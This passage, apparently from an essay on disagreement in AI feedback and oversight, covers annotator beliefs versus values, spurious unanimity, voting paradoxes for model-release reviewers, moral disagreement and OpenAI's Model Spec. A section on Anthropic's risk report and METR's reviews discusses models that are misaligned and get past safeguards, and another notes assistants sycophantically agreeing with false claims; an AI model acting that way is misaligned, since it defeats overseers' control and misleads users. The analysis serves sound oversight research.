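In simulations, they used these measurements to choose between asking for more information when many people have no preference, personalising the model when disagreement is persistent, and averaging the labels otherwise. This works well for distinguishing noise from values. But disagreement about facts is persistent too, so personalising the model would give people with false beliefs an assistant that agrees with them. Repetition also can't reveal that an annotator misunderstands the instructions if they do so in the same way every time.

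Repeated answers could also show how strongly people feel, since someone with only a slight preference should change their answer more often. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many repetitions this takes. One comparison per person isn't enough to find the option with the highest average benefit, however many people answer. With suitable methods, the number of repetitions needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two options. Each time Δ becomes ten times smaller, each person has to answer only a fixed number of extra times.

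This is harder than it sounds, because the mathematics assumes that each answer is independent and people remember what they said before. Existing data also contain little repetition. A public site where people vote between AI responses had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, and those weren't necessarily repeats of the same comparison.

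### Asking for beliefs and reasons

To separate annotators' beliefs from their values, a developer has to ask about them, and the simplest way is to state the disputed fact in the question. If the developer tells annotators to assume a 2% chance of failure, those who disagreed only about that chance will all choose "install", while those who think a failure would cost 100 will still choose "wait".

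Annotators' beliefs also help to interpret choices they have already made. Someone who refuses the update while believing it has a 10% chance of failing must think a failure would be more than 9 times as bad as a success would be good, since 0.90 − (0.10 × 9) is zero. If they believe the chance is 2%, they must think it would be more than 49 times as bad. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a general theory of this kind, in which developers model what evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour to recover the evaluators' values from mistaken feedback.

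Developers could instead try to correct annotators' beliefs before collecting labels. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of what the system currently does, because a selective sample would manipulate them. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a model's simulation of a response's consequences before they judge the response. This should help when the simulation is accurate, but an inaccurate one could give every evaluator the same false belief, and their agreement would then hide the error.

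Open-ended reasons are harder to trust. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One person had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. When shown the other response, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

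So people may make up their written reasons after choosing. Still, these participants were judging unfamiliar text and may not have cared much about it. Wu notes that in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of such swaps. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) also cites research suggesting that reasons contain useful information, in which summaries of annotators' justifications represented their individual perspectives effectively. It seems safest to ask people for specific beliefs, such as a probability of failure, before asking for their choice.

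### Modelling groups and protecting the worst-off

A developer with good reason to think that groups hold different values doesn't have to combine their labels into one set of scores. *Labels have Human Values* describes a method for finding hidden groups of annotators with similar values while learning to predict each group's labels. Jury learning instead predicts how individual annotators would label something and lets the developer choose which groups to include, and in what proportions. Coyne observes that this treats annotators as having authority. It also makes the developer's choice visible, whereas pooling gives the most weight to whichever group supplied the most labels.

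Separate models don't explain why the groups differ. A program that sorts annotators by their labels would find the same groups of 600 and 400 people whether they disagreed about how bad failure would be or how likely it was. *Hidden Consensus* adds that a personalised model may still pick one response per prompt and so lose other responses the same person would accept.

When everyone has to live with one decision, a developer can choose the option that is best for whichever group does worst under it. This is the idea behind *max-min* methods. Suppose that the hospital's two groups give its options these scores:

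| Option | Group of 600 | Group of 400 | Average per person | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install tonight | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Wait | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Print the emergency records, then install | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 6 |

Averaging would lead to installing tonight. A max-min rule would lead to printing the records first, which is worse for the larger group but spares the smaller one a result it strongly dislikes. If the groups differ in values, that looks like a reasonable compromise.

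The rule ignores the size of the groups, so it would choose the same option if the smaller group had four members. It also rewards people for exaggerating how badly they would be affected. And if the 400 dislike installing tonight only because they overestimate the chance of failure, the rule makes everyone worse off because of that mistake.

Another problem with using Bradley-Terry scores is that the model depends only on the differences between one group's scores, so adding 6 to every score in the smaller group's column would leave its predicted choices unchanged. But the lower score for installing tonight would rise to 8, the lower score for printing the records first would rise only to 7, and the max-min rule would now select installing tonight. Comparisons between responses can't show which group is worse off, so the developer has to decide how to compare the groups before the rule can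 protect the worse-off one.

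## Agreement for different reasons

Annotators can give the same label for different reasons, so a developer who sees unanimous labels may miss a disagreement. Karl and Petra both marked the lock-picking response "harmful", Karl because he thought helping a burglar was extremely bad and Petra because she thought many of the people asking were burglars. In more extreme cases, people agree *only* because they disagree about both facts and values.

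### Two men who both want a duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. One of them will win and the other will die. They value the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| The first man wins | 1 | −5 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 |
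| The second man wins | −5 | 1 |

Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, his expected utility from fighting is (0.85 × 1) − (0.15 × 5), or 0.10, which is better than the 0 he gets by staying home. If both thought the chances were even, each would expect (0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 5), or −2, and neither would fight.

No other shared belief would make them both fight. A man with these utilities will fight only if he is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure of winning, and they can't both be right about that. If they agreed that the first man had a 90% chance, he would turn up and the second would back down.

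This is *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on a choice only because their differences in belief offset their differences in value. Gilboa and colleagues deny that the men's agreement gives society a reason to favour the duel, but they don't claim that anyone should stop it.

### The Pareto principle and its failure

Economists often assume the *Pareto principle*. Under its weak version, society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. The strong version adds that society should be indifferent between two options if everyone is, and should prefer one if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

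Suppose an official compares the duel with no duel by adding up the two men's utilities, perhaps giving one man more weight. If the first man wins, the total is his weight minus five times the second man's, which is positive only if he counts more than five times as much. The same is true in reverse if the second man wins. So unless one man counts at least five times as much as the other, the total is negative whoever wins, and the official should oppose the duel whatever the odds. But the Pareto principle requires the official to favour it, since both men do. The official can follow the principle only by giving one man more than five times the other's weight, which means largely ignoring the other.

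Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published a general result of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin published another in 1995. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) summarises the second. It assumes that each person maximises expected utility, that society must do so too, using a single set of probabilities and a single set of utilities, and that people differ enough in both. If society obeys the weak Pareto principle, it has to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, regardless of what anyone else thinks, and it can't obey the strong version.

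Gilboa and colleagues respond by applying the principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. Society must be indifferent between two such options whenever every individual is. They prove that this holds exactly when society's probabilities are a linear combination of individuals' probabilities, and its utilities are a linear combination of their utilities. Weighted averages are linear combinations of this kind. In the duel, averaging with equal weights gives each man a 50% chance of winning and gives the duel a utility of −2, so society would prefer that the men stay at home.

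Averaging can also overrule people in less dramatic cases. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* adapts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in which two people, Alice and Bob, choose between options x and y. Alice thinks the first of two possible situations is 20% likely, and Bob thinks it is 70% likely. The table gives their utilities in the first situation before the slash and in the second after it.

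| | Utilities of x | Utilities of y | Expected utility of x | Expected utility of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (20% and 80%) | 10 / 3 | 1 / 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob (70% and 30%) | 2 / 9 | 9 / 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average (45% and 55%) | 6 / 6 | 5 / 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but averaging their probabilities and utilities favors x. Raiffa, who had a panel of expert advisers in mind, thought the decision-maker should go with the averages. Metschl is less sure. Alice and Bob might know that they differ about both probabilities and utilities and still insist on y, and it isn't obvious that a planner may ignore them.

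The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a milder restriction, which counts a shared preference only if it is *robust*, meaning that each person would still hold it if they kept their own utilities but used anyone else's probabilities. Neither duellist would still want to fight if he adopted his opponent's belief, so their agreement fails the test. Petra's label fails too, because she would call the response harmless if she adopted Karl's figure of 3%.

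Mongin raises another problem for averaging, which arises even when people agree about a probability. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 1% of the balls are white, look at it and put it back. Each then separately estimates the probability that the two of them drew an even number of white balls, counting zero as even. The number is even only if both balls were the same colour, so a person who drew white answers 1% and a person who drew black answers 99%. If both answer 1%, the average is also 1%, but an observer who understands the set-up can work out that both balls were white and the number is certainly even.

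The two people would also have worked this out if they had heard each other's answers, much as Daniel learned from Ruth repeating her answer about the servers. Safety reviewers who report separately could make a similar mistake. If each finds a different half of a problem, and each half is harmless alone, both may wrongly report a low risk, and neither could have discovered the error from their own findings.

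### Mongin's argument about reasons

The impossibility results depend on how society is supposed to make decisions. Mongin also gives a philosophical argument that doesn't:

1. An observer who ranks one option above another on society's behalf needs a reason.
2. The fact that people prefer an option isn't, taken alone, such a reason.
3. The observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them.
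4. When people agree for conflicting reasons, nothing in their preferences or reasons shows which reasons the observer should adopt.
5. So their agreement doesn't oblige the observer to share their preference.

In Mongin's example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge from a poor, traditional country to its rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people consider their way of life backward, and they hope and believe that the bridge will destroy it. The rest treasure that way of life, and believe the bridge will bring a few conveniences and leave it intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't base its case for the bridge on this agreement.

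He thinks the problem can arise without any difference in belief. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants the first result and puts up with the second, and the reverse is true of the other group. This isn't spurious unanimity in the strict sense used here, because only their values differ. It also seems much less troubling, because everyone knows what they are getting and would still choose it tomorrow.

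Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt. If the people who will live with a bridge all want it, that looks like some reason to build it, whatever their reasons for wanting it. Mongin accepts part of this. He distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic principle that citizens have the right to decide, and agrees that a unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even when the voters had conflicting motives. But he rejects the further inference that what they all chose is better for society. The organisation could therefore respect a referendum on the bridge, but shouldn't treat the result as evidence that the bridge will do any good.

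### When people are unsure of the probabilities

Each duellist has a definite probability in mind, but people often have only a range. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which the French government thinks a climate policy leaves a 10% to 50% chance of severe warming, and the British government thinks the chance is 40% to 60%. If a person counts an option as better only when it is better at every probability in their range, the Pareto principle is easier to satisfy. The European Commission can obey it by using only the probabilities that both governments find plausible, from 40% to 50%.

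If the ranges don't overlap, the Commission can obey the principle only by ignoring one government's interests. Danan and colleagues then restrict the principle to options whose outcomes everyone values in the same way. This lets the Commission use any probability between the lowest and highest that either government finds plausible.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that people can reach a spurious agreement even when they share the same range of probabilities. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. Depending on international events, the reform is worth either 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, or −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Both put the chance of the events that favour Ann at between 20% and 80%.

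Ann won't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because at 80% she expects (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 70) = 10 from it. Bob won't say so either, because he expects 10 at 20%. They agree only because each has picked the end of the range that suits them. Whatever happens, one politician gains 30 and the other loses 70, so the average is always −20, and society can still say that the status quo is at least as good.

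Kurata and Nakamura prove that if society must always respect shared doubts of this kind, it generally has to adopt one person's values and ignore everyone else's, even if they all have the same range of beliefs. This doesn't apply when people share a single precise probability. Their remedy is again to respect such doubts only where people value the outcomes in the same way. Reviewers who all decline to call an AI system safe may be in Ann and Bob's position, so it is worth asking each of them which possibility they have in mind.

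### Voting on conditions or on the decision

People with the same values can also agree on a decision for different reasons. Suppose Priya, Lars and Noor will each approve an AI model's release only if the safety tests are reliable and thieves can't copy the model.

| Reviewer | Tests are reliable | Model is secure | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lars | No | Yes | No |
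| Noor | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority rejects release. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern, now called the *discursive dilemma*, in courts with several judges. The reviewers release the model if they vote on each condition and apply the rule to the results, but not if they vote directly on release. In the direct vote, Lars and Noor form a majority against release, although they disagree about both conditions.

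Which procedure is better depends partly on which mistake is worse. Suppose each reviewer is right about each condition 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. The chance that they release the model is then:

| What is true | Voting on the conditions | Voting on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80% | 70% |
| Only one holds | 9% | 7% |
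| Neither holds | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the conditions leads to more correct releases and more mistaken ones. A developer that fears a bad release far more than a delay should therefore lean towards voting on the decision. But that vote leaves no agreed explanation, so the developer won't know whether to improve the tests or the security. Voting on the conditions provides one, but it also lets reviewers manipulate the result. If Lars wants to block the release, he can vote "no" on security as well, and the model will fail that condition by two votes to one.

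Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered procedures that meet three requirements:

- The procedure works for every consistent combination of opinions that people might hold.
- Everyone's opinion counts equally.
- The group's judgement on each claim depends only on how people judged that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

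If the claims include two independent conditions and the statement that both hold, no such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

Among the three reviewers, "the tests are reliable", "the model is secure" and "the conditions don't both hold" each have two supporters. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three claims, which can't all be true. If two aren't enough, the group must reject "the tests are reliable" and accept its denial, which has one supporter. One supporter is then enough for any claim, so the group must also accept "both conditions hold", which contradicts that denial.

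To avoid this, a group has to give something up. Voting only on the conditions means treating the decision differently from the other claims. Letting Priya decide everything means people no longer count equally. Requiring unanimity would leave the three reviewers with no judgement on any of these claims.

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes a worse case. If release requires a model to meet three conditions and each of three reviewers rejects a different one, all three oppose release, but every condition passes by two votes to one. Requiring more than two-thirds support for each condition would prevent this. But if a model had to meet at least two of four conditions, any method of voting on each condition separately would sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict, unless one person decided everything.

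Nehring argues that overriding a unanimous judgment is sometimes acceptable. Suppose two people are considering an investment that returns ten times the stake if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One thinks the first event is 90% likely and the second 10% likely, and the other thinks the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, just too low to invest. If their probabilities for each event are averaged, each event is 50% likely and the chance of success is 25%, which makes the investment look excellent.

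If the money is theirs, Nehring thinks there is a strong case for respecting their refusal, since people may generally make their own mistakes. If they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences matter only as information. When they have already shared what they know, and the events really are independent, Nehring thinks they could be right to invest on the basis of their averaged judgements. He admits that this is odd, because either trustee acting alone would be right to refuse.

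People who review AI systems are more like trustees than investors, because most of the risk falls on others. That is a good reason not to treat their agreement as decisive, but a weaker reason to release a system that every reviewer opposes, partly because the result depends on how the probabilities are combined. Taking the geometric average of 0.9 and 0.1 makes each event only 30% likely, and the chance of success returns to 9%.

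### Agreement that doesn't need shared reasons

Some political and legal thinkers see agreement without shared reasons as an achievement. John Rawls asked how a society could be stable and just when its members will never share a religion or a philosophy. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same basic principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own outlooks, without having to convert one another. For example, a Christian might support freedom of conscience because she believes compelled faith is worthless, while a secular liberal might support it because he believes people should direct their own lives.

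Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so they tolerated each other only while neither was strong enough to win. An overlapping consensus would survive a change in the balance of power, because each side supports the principle itself.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar point about particular decisions, which he said often rest on *incompletely theorized agreements*. People may agree to protect an endangered species even though some value nature for its own sake, some want to keep ecosystems stable, and some think the species might yield a medicine. Judges who disagree about the foundations of law can likewise agree on who should win a case. Sunstein thought that leaving the reasons unsettled saves time, lets people show each other respect, and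 spares the losing side from having its deepest beliefs rejected.

The reasons for protecting a species can all be good at once, and someone who learns the others' reasons has no cause to change their mind. But the duellists' reasons can't both be good, because each depends on the other man being wrong about who will win. Levi's test separates the two cases fairly well. If they adopted each other's factual beliefs, the Christian and the secular liberal would probably still support freedom of conscience, whereas each duellist would expect to lose and would no longer want to fight.

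Rawls and Sunstein were also mainly asking what terms people can live under. A lasting agreement may be enough for that purpose. When people want to know whether an AI system is dangerous, it matters much more whether their reasons for agreeing are true.

### METR and Anthropic on misalignment

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part in October. Anthropic and METR both concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

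Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be likely to mitigate much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

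Anthropic and METR agreed on a factual question, how likely a catastrophe was. This isn't spurious unanimity in the strict sense, because no difference in values had to cancel out a difference in belief. They also shared a reason, since the first claim in Anthropic's own argument is that capabilities are limited. However, "low" isn't a number, so both organisations could use it even if one expected more danger and also tolerated more. METR's published reasons don't suggest this, but stating probabilities would rule it out.

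The agreement is fragile, though. Suppose a model will cause a catastrophe only if it is capable enough to do so, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. In this invented example, both organisations put the chance that the model is capable enough at 1%. The developer puts the chance that such a model would be misaligned and get past the safeguards at 1%, and the evaluator puts it at 20%. Their estimates of the total risk are 0.01% and 0.2%, and both might call that low. If a later model is 80% likely to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the estimates rise to 0.8% and 16%.

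So anyone who cites METR's agreement as support for Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards is misreporting it. The agreement is also not fully independent evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. However, Anthropic made no redactions, and the review changed none of their conclusions.

A second review followed in November, with much more access to the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. Automated AI research is a different danger from misalignment, so the two reviews don't conflict. Still, the second review's finding is a reason not to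 rely for long on any argument that the models can't do much.

### The coalition against Anthropic

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, people who rarely agree about AI signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* against it. The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent AI debate; and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, associates Verdon with e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants AI to develop faster. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition".

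The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

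Suppose a safety researcher signs because they want AI to slow down and think that weakening Anthropic will slow it. An accelerationist signs because they want AI to speed up and think that weakening Anthropic, which lobbies for regulation, will speed it up. Like the duellists' agreement, theirs would be spurious unanimity in the strict sense, because at most one of them could be right about the effect, and either would refuse to sign if they adopted the other's belief.

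The published reasons don't support this reading. Someone who wants AI development to speed up and someone who wants it to stop can both object to a company that says one thing and does another, or fear that one company will gain too much power. If those are their real reasons, their agreement is closer to the kind Sunstein describes, since they condemn the same conduct without agreeing on what AI's future should be.

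But people can sign a text without sharing all of its reasons, and the signing form asks for a name, email address, title and affiliation, not an explanation. Some of the wording also suits opposite complaints. One person may call regulation "self-serving" because it is too weak to restrain Anthropic, and another because it is strict enough to keep out competitors. If the signatories stopped using the word "safe", some might say that Anthropic should stop building more powerful systems, and others only that it should stop advertising itself as more responsible than its rivals.

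Levi's test would help here. Someone could ask each signatory what they expect to happen to AI development if the statement succeeds, and whether they would still sign if they expected what the others do. Those who think that Anthropic misleads people would probably say yes. They might still disagree about what to do next, since a law that slowed down every AI company could please Soares and appal Verdon.

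## Choosing a procedure when the kind of dispute is uncertain

Overseers often have to act before anyone has asked people for their reasons. Even overseers who know the reasons may not know how to proceed. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) argues that the right sort of procedure is fairly obvious for most kinds of disagreement, but not for moral disagreements.

Suppose an AI system is making plans for two friends who want to see a film but disagree about whether the cinema is open. The system should try to find out the truth, using what each friend believes as evidence. Robinson calls this an *epistemic* solution. If the system already knows that the cinema is closed, it needn't plan a trip there out of respect for the friend who thinks it's open.

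Carla and Dan want to go on holiday together, but she wants to ski and he wants to snorkel. There is no fact about which is better, so the system should look for a *compromise*, a plan that is fair to both.

Emma thinks she and Fred are morally obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they aren't. Both would like to keep taking holidays, but only if it's morally permissible, so their desires don't conflict as Carla's and Dan's do. The system could treat their opinions as evidence about what is right, look for a compromise, or use a *moral* solution, which applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what.

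### Three ways to handle a moral disagreement

The crudest moral solution is for designers to pick the theory they think is true, but this doesn't help people who reject that theory. Designers could instead look for principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights. Or they could use principles that people *would* accept behind what Rawls called a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone might argue that people behind the veil would choose self-driving cars that minimise total harm and give no special weight to their own passengers. Others could doubt this, or ask why that hypothetical choice matters if most real people prefer cars that protect their passengers. Robinson thinks the search for agreement is a good first step but usually leaves some disagreement unresolved.

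Compromise solutions combine people's moral judgements. For example, researchers asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority for a donated kidney and turned the answers into weights that a matching program could use.

Epistemic solutions use the same judgements to estimate how likely each moral view is to be true. A popular rule then selects the option with the highest expected moral value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the holiday money is a moral loss of 100 if Emma is right, and giving it away is a loss of 5 if Fred is right. If each is 50% likely to be right, the expected loss is 50 for keeping the money and 2.5 for giving it away, so the system would recommend giving it away.

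The system would recommend giving whenever Emma's view is more than about 4.8% likely to be true (5 ÷ 105). Suppose 95 people out of 100 sided with Fred. He would win a vote, but if the system treated Emma's 5% share as the probability that she is right, it would still tell the couple to give. Fred could also fairly object to the figure of 100, since he doesn't think keeping the money is wrong at all.

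Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest, but finds no general reason to prefer compromise solutions over epistemic ones, or the reverse. People may be no more likely to accept a compromise, since an epistemic solution can also give everyone an equal say. Combining many people's views might bring a system closer to the moral truth, or it might produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as the physics people would choose by voting.

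She also assumes that there are moral facts. If there aren't, she says, compromise may be the only kind of solution that makes sense.

### Choosing by moral risk

Robinson proposes choosing the procedure with the least *moral risk*, which she defines as "the chance of getting things wrong morally and what you thereby risk". An option that every plausible moral theory permits carries very little moral risk, while destroying the world to end all suffering carries an enormous amount.

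Robinson's main example is a law requiring seatbelts. Some people think the law is morally required because it would save lives, and others find it repugnant because it restricts freedom. An AI system might use a voting method and arrive at a small fine for not wearing a belt. But people may also disagree about whether to settle the question by voting. The system could put that to a vote as well, or treat people's opinions about voting as evidence, but people could disagree about either approach. Eventually the designers have to choose a procedure that not everyone accepts, and Robinson wants them to choose the least risky one.

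This can rule out some bad procedures. Robinson compares a system that infers people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases with one that studies what moral philosophers think about a right to free healthcare. She says the first may be much riskier. People on both sides of the healthcare question could agree that it is, because shopping is such poor evidence of anyone's views on the question.

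It works less well when each procedure favours one side. Suppose a vote on seatbelts would lead to a small fine that many drivers ignore, while maximising expected moral value would lead to a strict law. A supporter of the strict law will think the vote is riskier, because more people would die, while an opponent will think maximising expected moral value is riskier, because it would lead to the strict law. They disagree about the procedures for the same reason they disagree about seatbelts.

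Robinson admits that her proposal doesn't clearly favour any of the three solutions or settle how to identify and weigh the risks. She also warns that epistemic solutions may be riskier than they look, because Emma and Fred may not agree on what counts as evidence of a moral obligation, whereas the two friends would agree on what counts as proof that the cinema is open.

### What a wrong choice costs

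Comparing risks is more useful for deciding what to do when nobody is sure what kind of disagreement they are dealing with, a question Robinson mostly leaves aside. The table shows what could happen if an overseer guesses wrong.

| Disagreement | Wrong procedure | Likely cost | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: did the backup finish? | Split the difference by updating half the records | If the backup failed, half the records are at risk | They may not, until the update fails |
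| Value: does privacy matter more than tonight's patients? | Ask the engineers to decide | The engineers' priorities decide, and staff mistake them for a technical finding | Somebody asks the engineers how they weighed the two |
| Inferential: what does a passed safety test show? | Ask fact-checkers | They confirm that the model passed, which nobody doubted | The reviewers still disagree |
| Verbal: is the update "reversible"? | Negotiate a compromise | People make concessions although they expect the same results | Somebody asks them to stop using the word |

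The fact-checkers can do harm as well as waste time. If they rate "the model passed its safety test" as true, Priya can cite the rating as support for her view that the model is safe. But Lars never denied that it passed. He thinks unsafe models usually pass too, and the fact-checkers haven't looked into whether that's true.

Some of these mistakes are much easier to notice than others. If a manager guesses that Ruth and Daniel disagree about whether the backup finished, checks the log and finds that it did, but Daniel still refuses the update, the manager learns that the guess was wrong or incomplete. But if the manager guesses that they disagree about values and proposes printing the emergency records as a compromise, they may both sign without anyone opening the log.

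So it makes sense to check the facts early if checking takes little effort, even when a clash of values seems more likely. Suppose the manager thinks there is only a 20% chance that the dispute is about the backup, and that if it is, Daniel is as likely to be right as Ruth. If the manager skips the log to save a minute, there is still a 10% chance of updating without a backup, which is a large risk to take for so little time.

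There is less reason to start with the facts when checking them is slow. Participants in FRI's study of AI risk spent eight weeks on their disagreement and hardly changed their forecasts. If a hospital insisted on settling every fact before it discussed values, anyone who disliked the likely decision could delay it by repeatedly asking for more research.

### Why people mislabel disagreements

People can also gain by presenting a value disagreement as factual, because this lets them borrow the authority of experts. Suppose the hospital's director wants to install the update and announces, "Our engineers have determined that it's safe." The engineers found a 2% chance of failure. The director added the judgement that 2% is low enough, but Daniel now seems to be arguing with the engineers instead of the director.

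Presenting a factual disagreement as one about values lets people avoid evidence. Suppose a software supplier advertises that 2% of its updates fail, when the true figure is 10%. If a customer questions the figure, the supplier might reply that the decision depends only on how much risk the customer is comfortable with. Any decision depends partly on that, but the reply distracts the customer from asking for the failure records. A customer who keeps asking for the correct figure may also look intolerant of other people's values.

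A sudden change in how someone labels a dispute is a reason for suspicion. Someone might oppose a seatbelt law on the grounds that seatbelts don't save lives, then say, once good data arrives, that the real issue was always freedom. They could do this without lying. Freedom may have been the issue all along, since people often don't know their own cruxes, or they may have believed that seatbelts were useless *because* they disliked the law, as Liu and Ditto's work on moral dilemmas would suggest.

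One remedy is to ask people to commit to a position before the evidence arrives. The director, who says the question is factual, should name the failure rate at which she would refuse the update. The supplier, who says it's about values, should say whether it would still recommend the update if 10% of updates failed. They could still answer dishonestly, but others would notice if they later changed their position. This doesn't help much with disputes about the distant future, where nobody expects decisive evidence for years.

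AI assistants can add to the temptation, because the two tested in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* resisted pressure least on matters of value. If that is typical, a user could more easily get an assistant to agree with a false claim by presenting it as a personal conviction.

### OpenAI's rules for facts and contested values

AI companies have to decide in advance how their models should handle both kinds of question. OpenAI does this in its *Model Spec*, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

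The main rule is that users and developers can ask a model to take a particular view, but the model shouldn't guess which view they would like. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone or style based on hints from the user, but truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults that "can only be overridden by explicit instructions". *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that the October version keeps objectivity as a strong default.

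This rule is sensible for both facts and values. If a libertarian and a socialist each ask whether a higher minimum wage would destroy jobs, they should get the same evidence. If they ask whether the government *should* raise it, neither should get an argument for the view they already hold unless they ask for one.

The rule doesn't define an objective answer, though, and what counts as objective depends on the kind of question. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version of the Spec, which described the aim as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". That approach suits the question of whether to raise the minimum wage, but it would work badly for the question of whether the Earth is flat, unless the model first dismissed most of the viewpoints for having unreliable sources. People who disagree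 about a fact often also disagree about which sources to trust.

The model also has to sort claims that users make in passing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Suppose a user asks, "Since the minimum wage is theft, how can I persuade my boss to oppose it?" The premise is a moral claim phrased as a fact, so a model that corrected it as an error would be taking a side. The model should, however, correct a false factual premise such as "since the minimum wage was abolished last year".

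OpenAI accepts that better models won't make this problem go away. It contrasts mathematics, where intelligence can often replace detailed rules, with questions that have no moral answer everyone can agree on. It says that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on those questions. OpenAI also says it doesn't want models to obey or ignore instructions according to what OpenAI thinks is good for society, because it would then be judging moral questions for everyone.

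In Robinson's terms, OpenAI combines two solutions. Letting users and developers choose a viewpoint is close to a compromise. The Spec also has hard rules that nobody can override, such as those against helping to cause catastrophes. These work like a moral solution because they apply whatever the user believes.

A model may question a user's personal choice but shouldn't make it for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on this from the October version of the Spec. A model can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their actual decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The most useful examples for separating facts from values would be questions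 that mix the two, such as whether an AI model is "safe enough" to release.

Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Outsiders can probably check whether a model has followed a rule more easily than whether it has shown good judgement. A model with good judgement might handle an unforeseen question better, but it would also have more freedom to decide for itself whether the question is about facts or values.

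### Who decides, and who would notice a mistake

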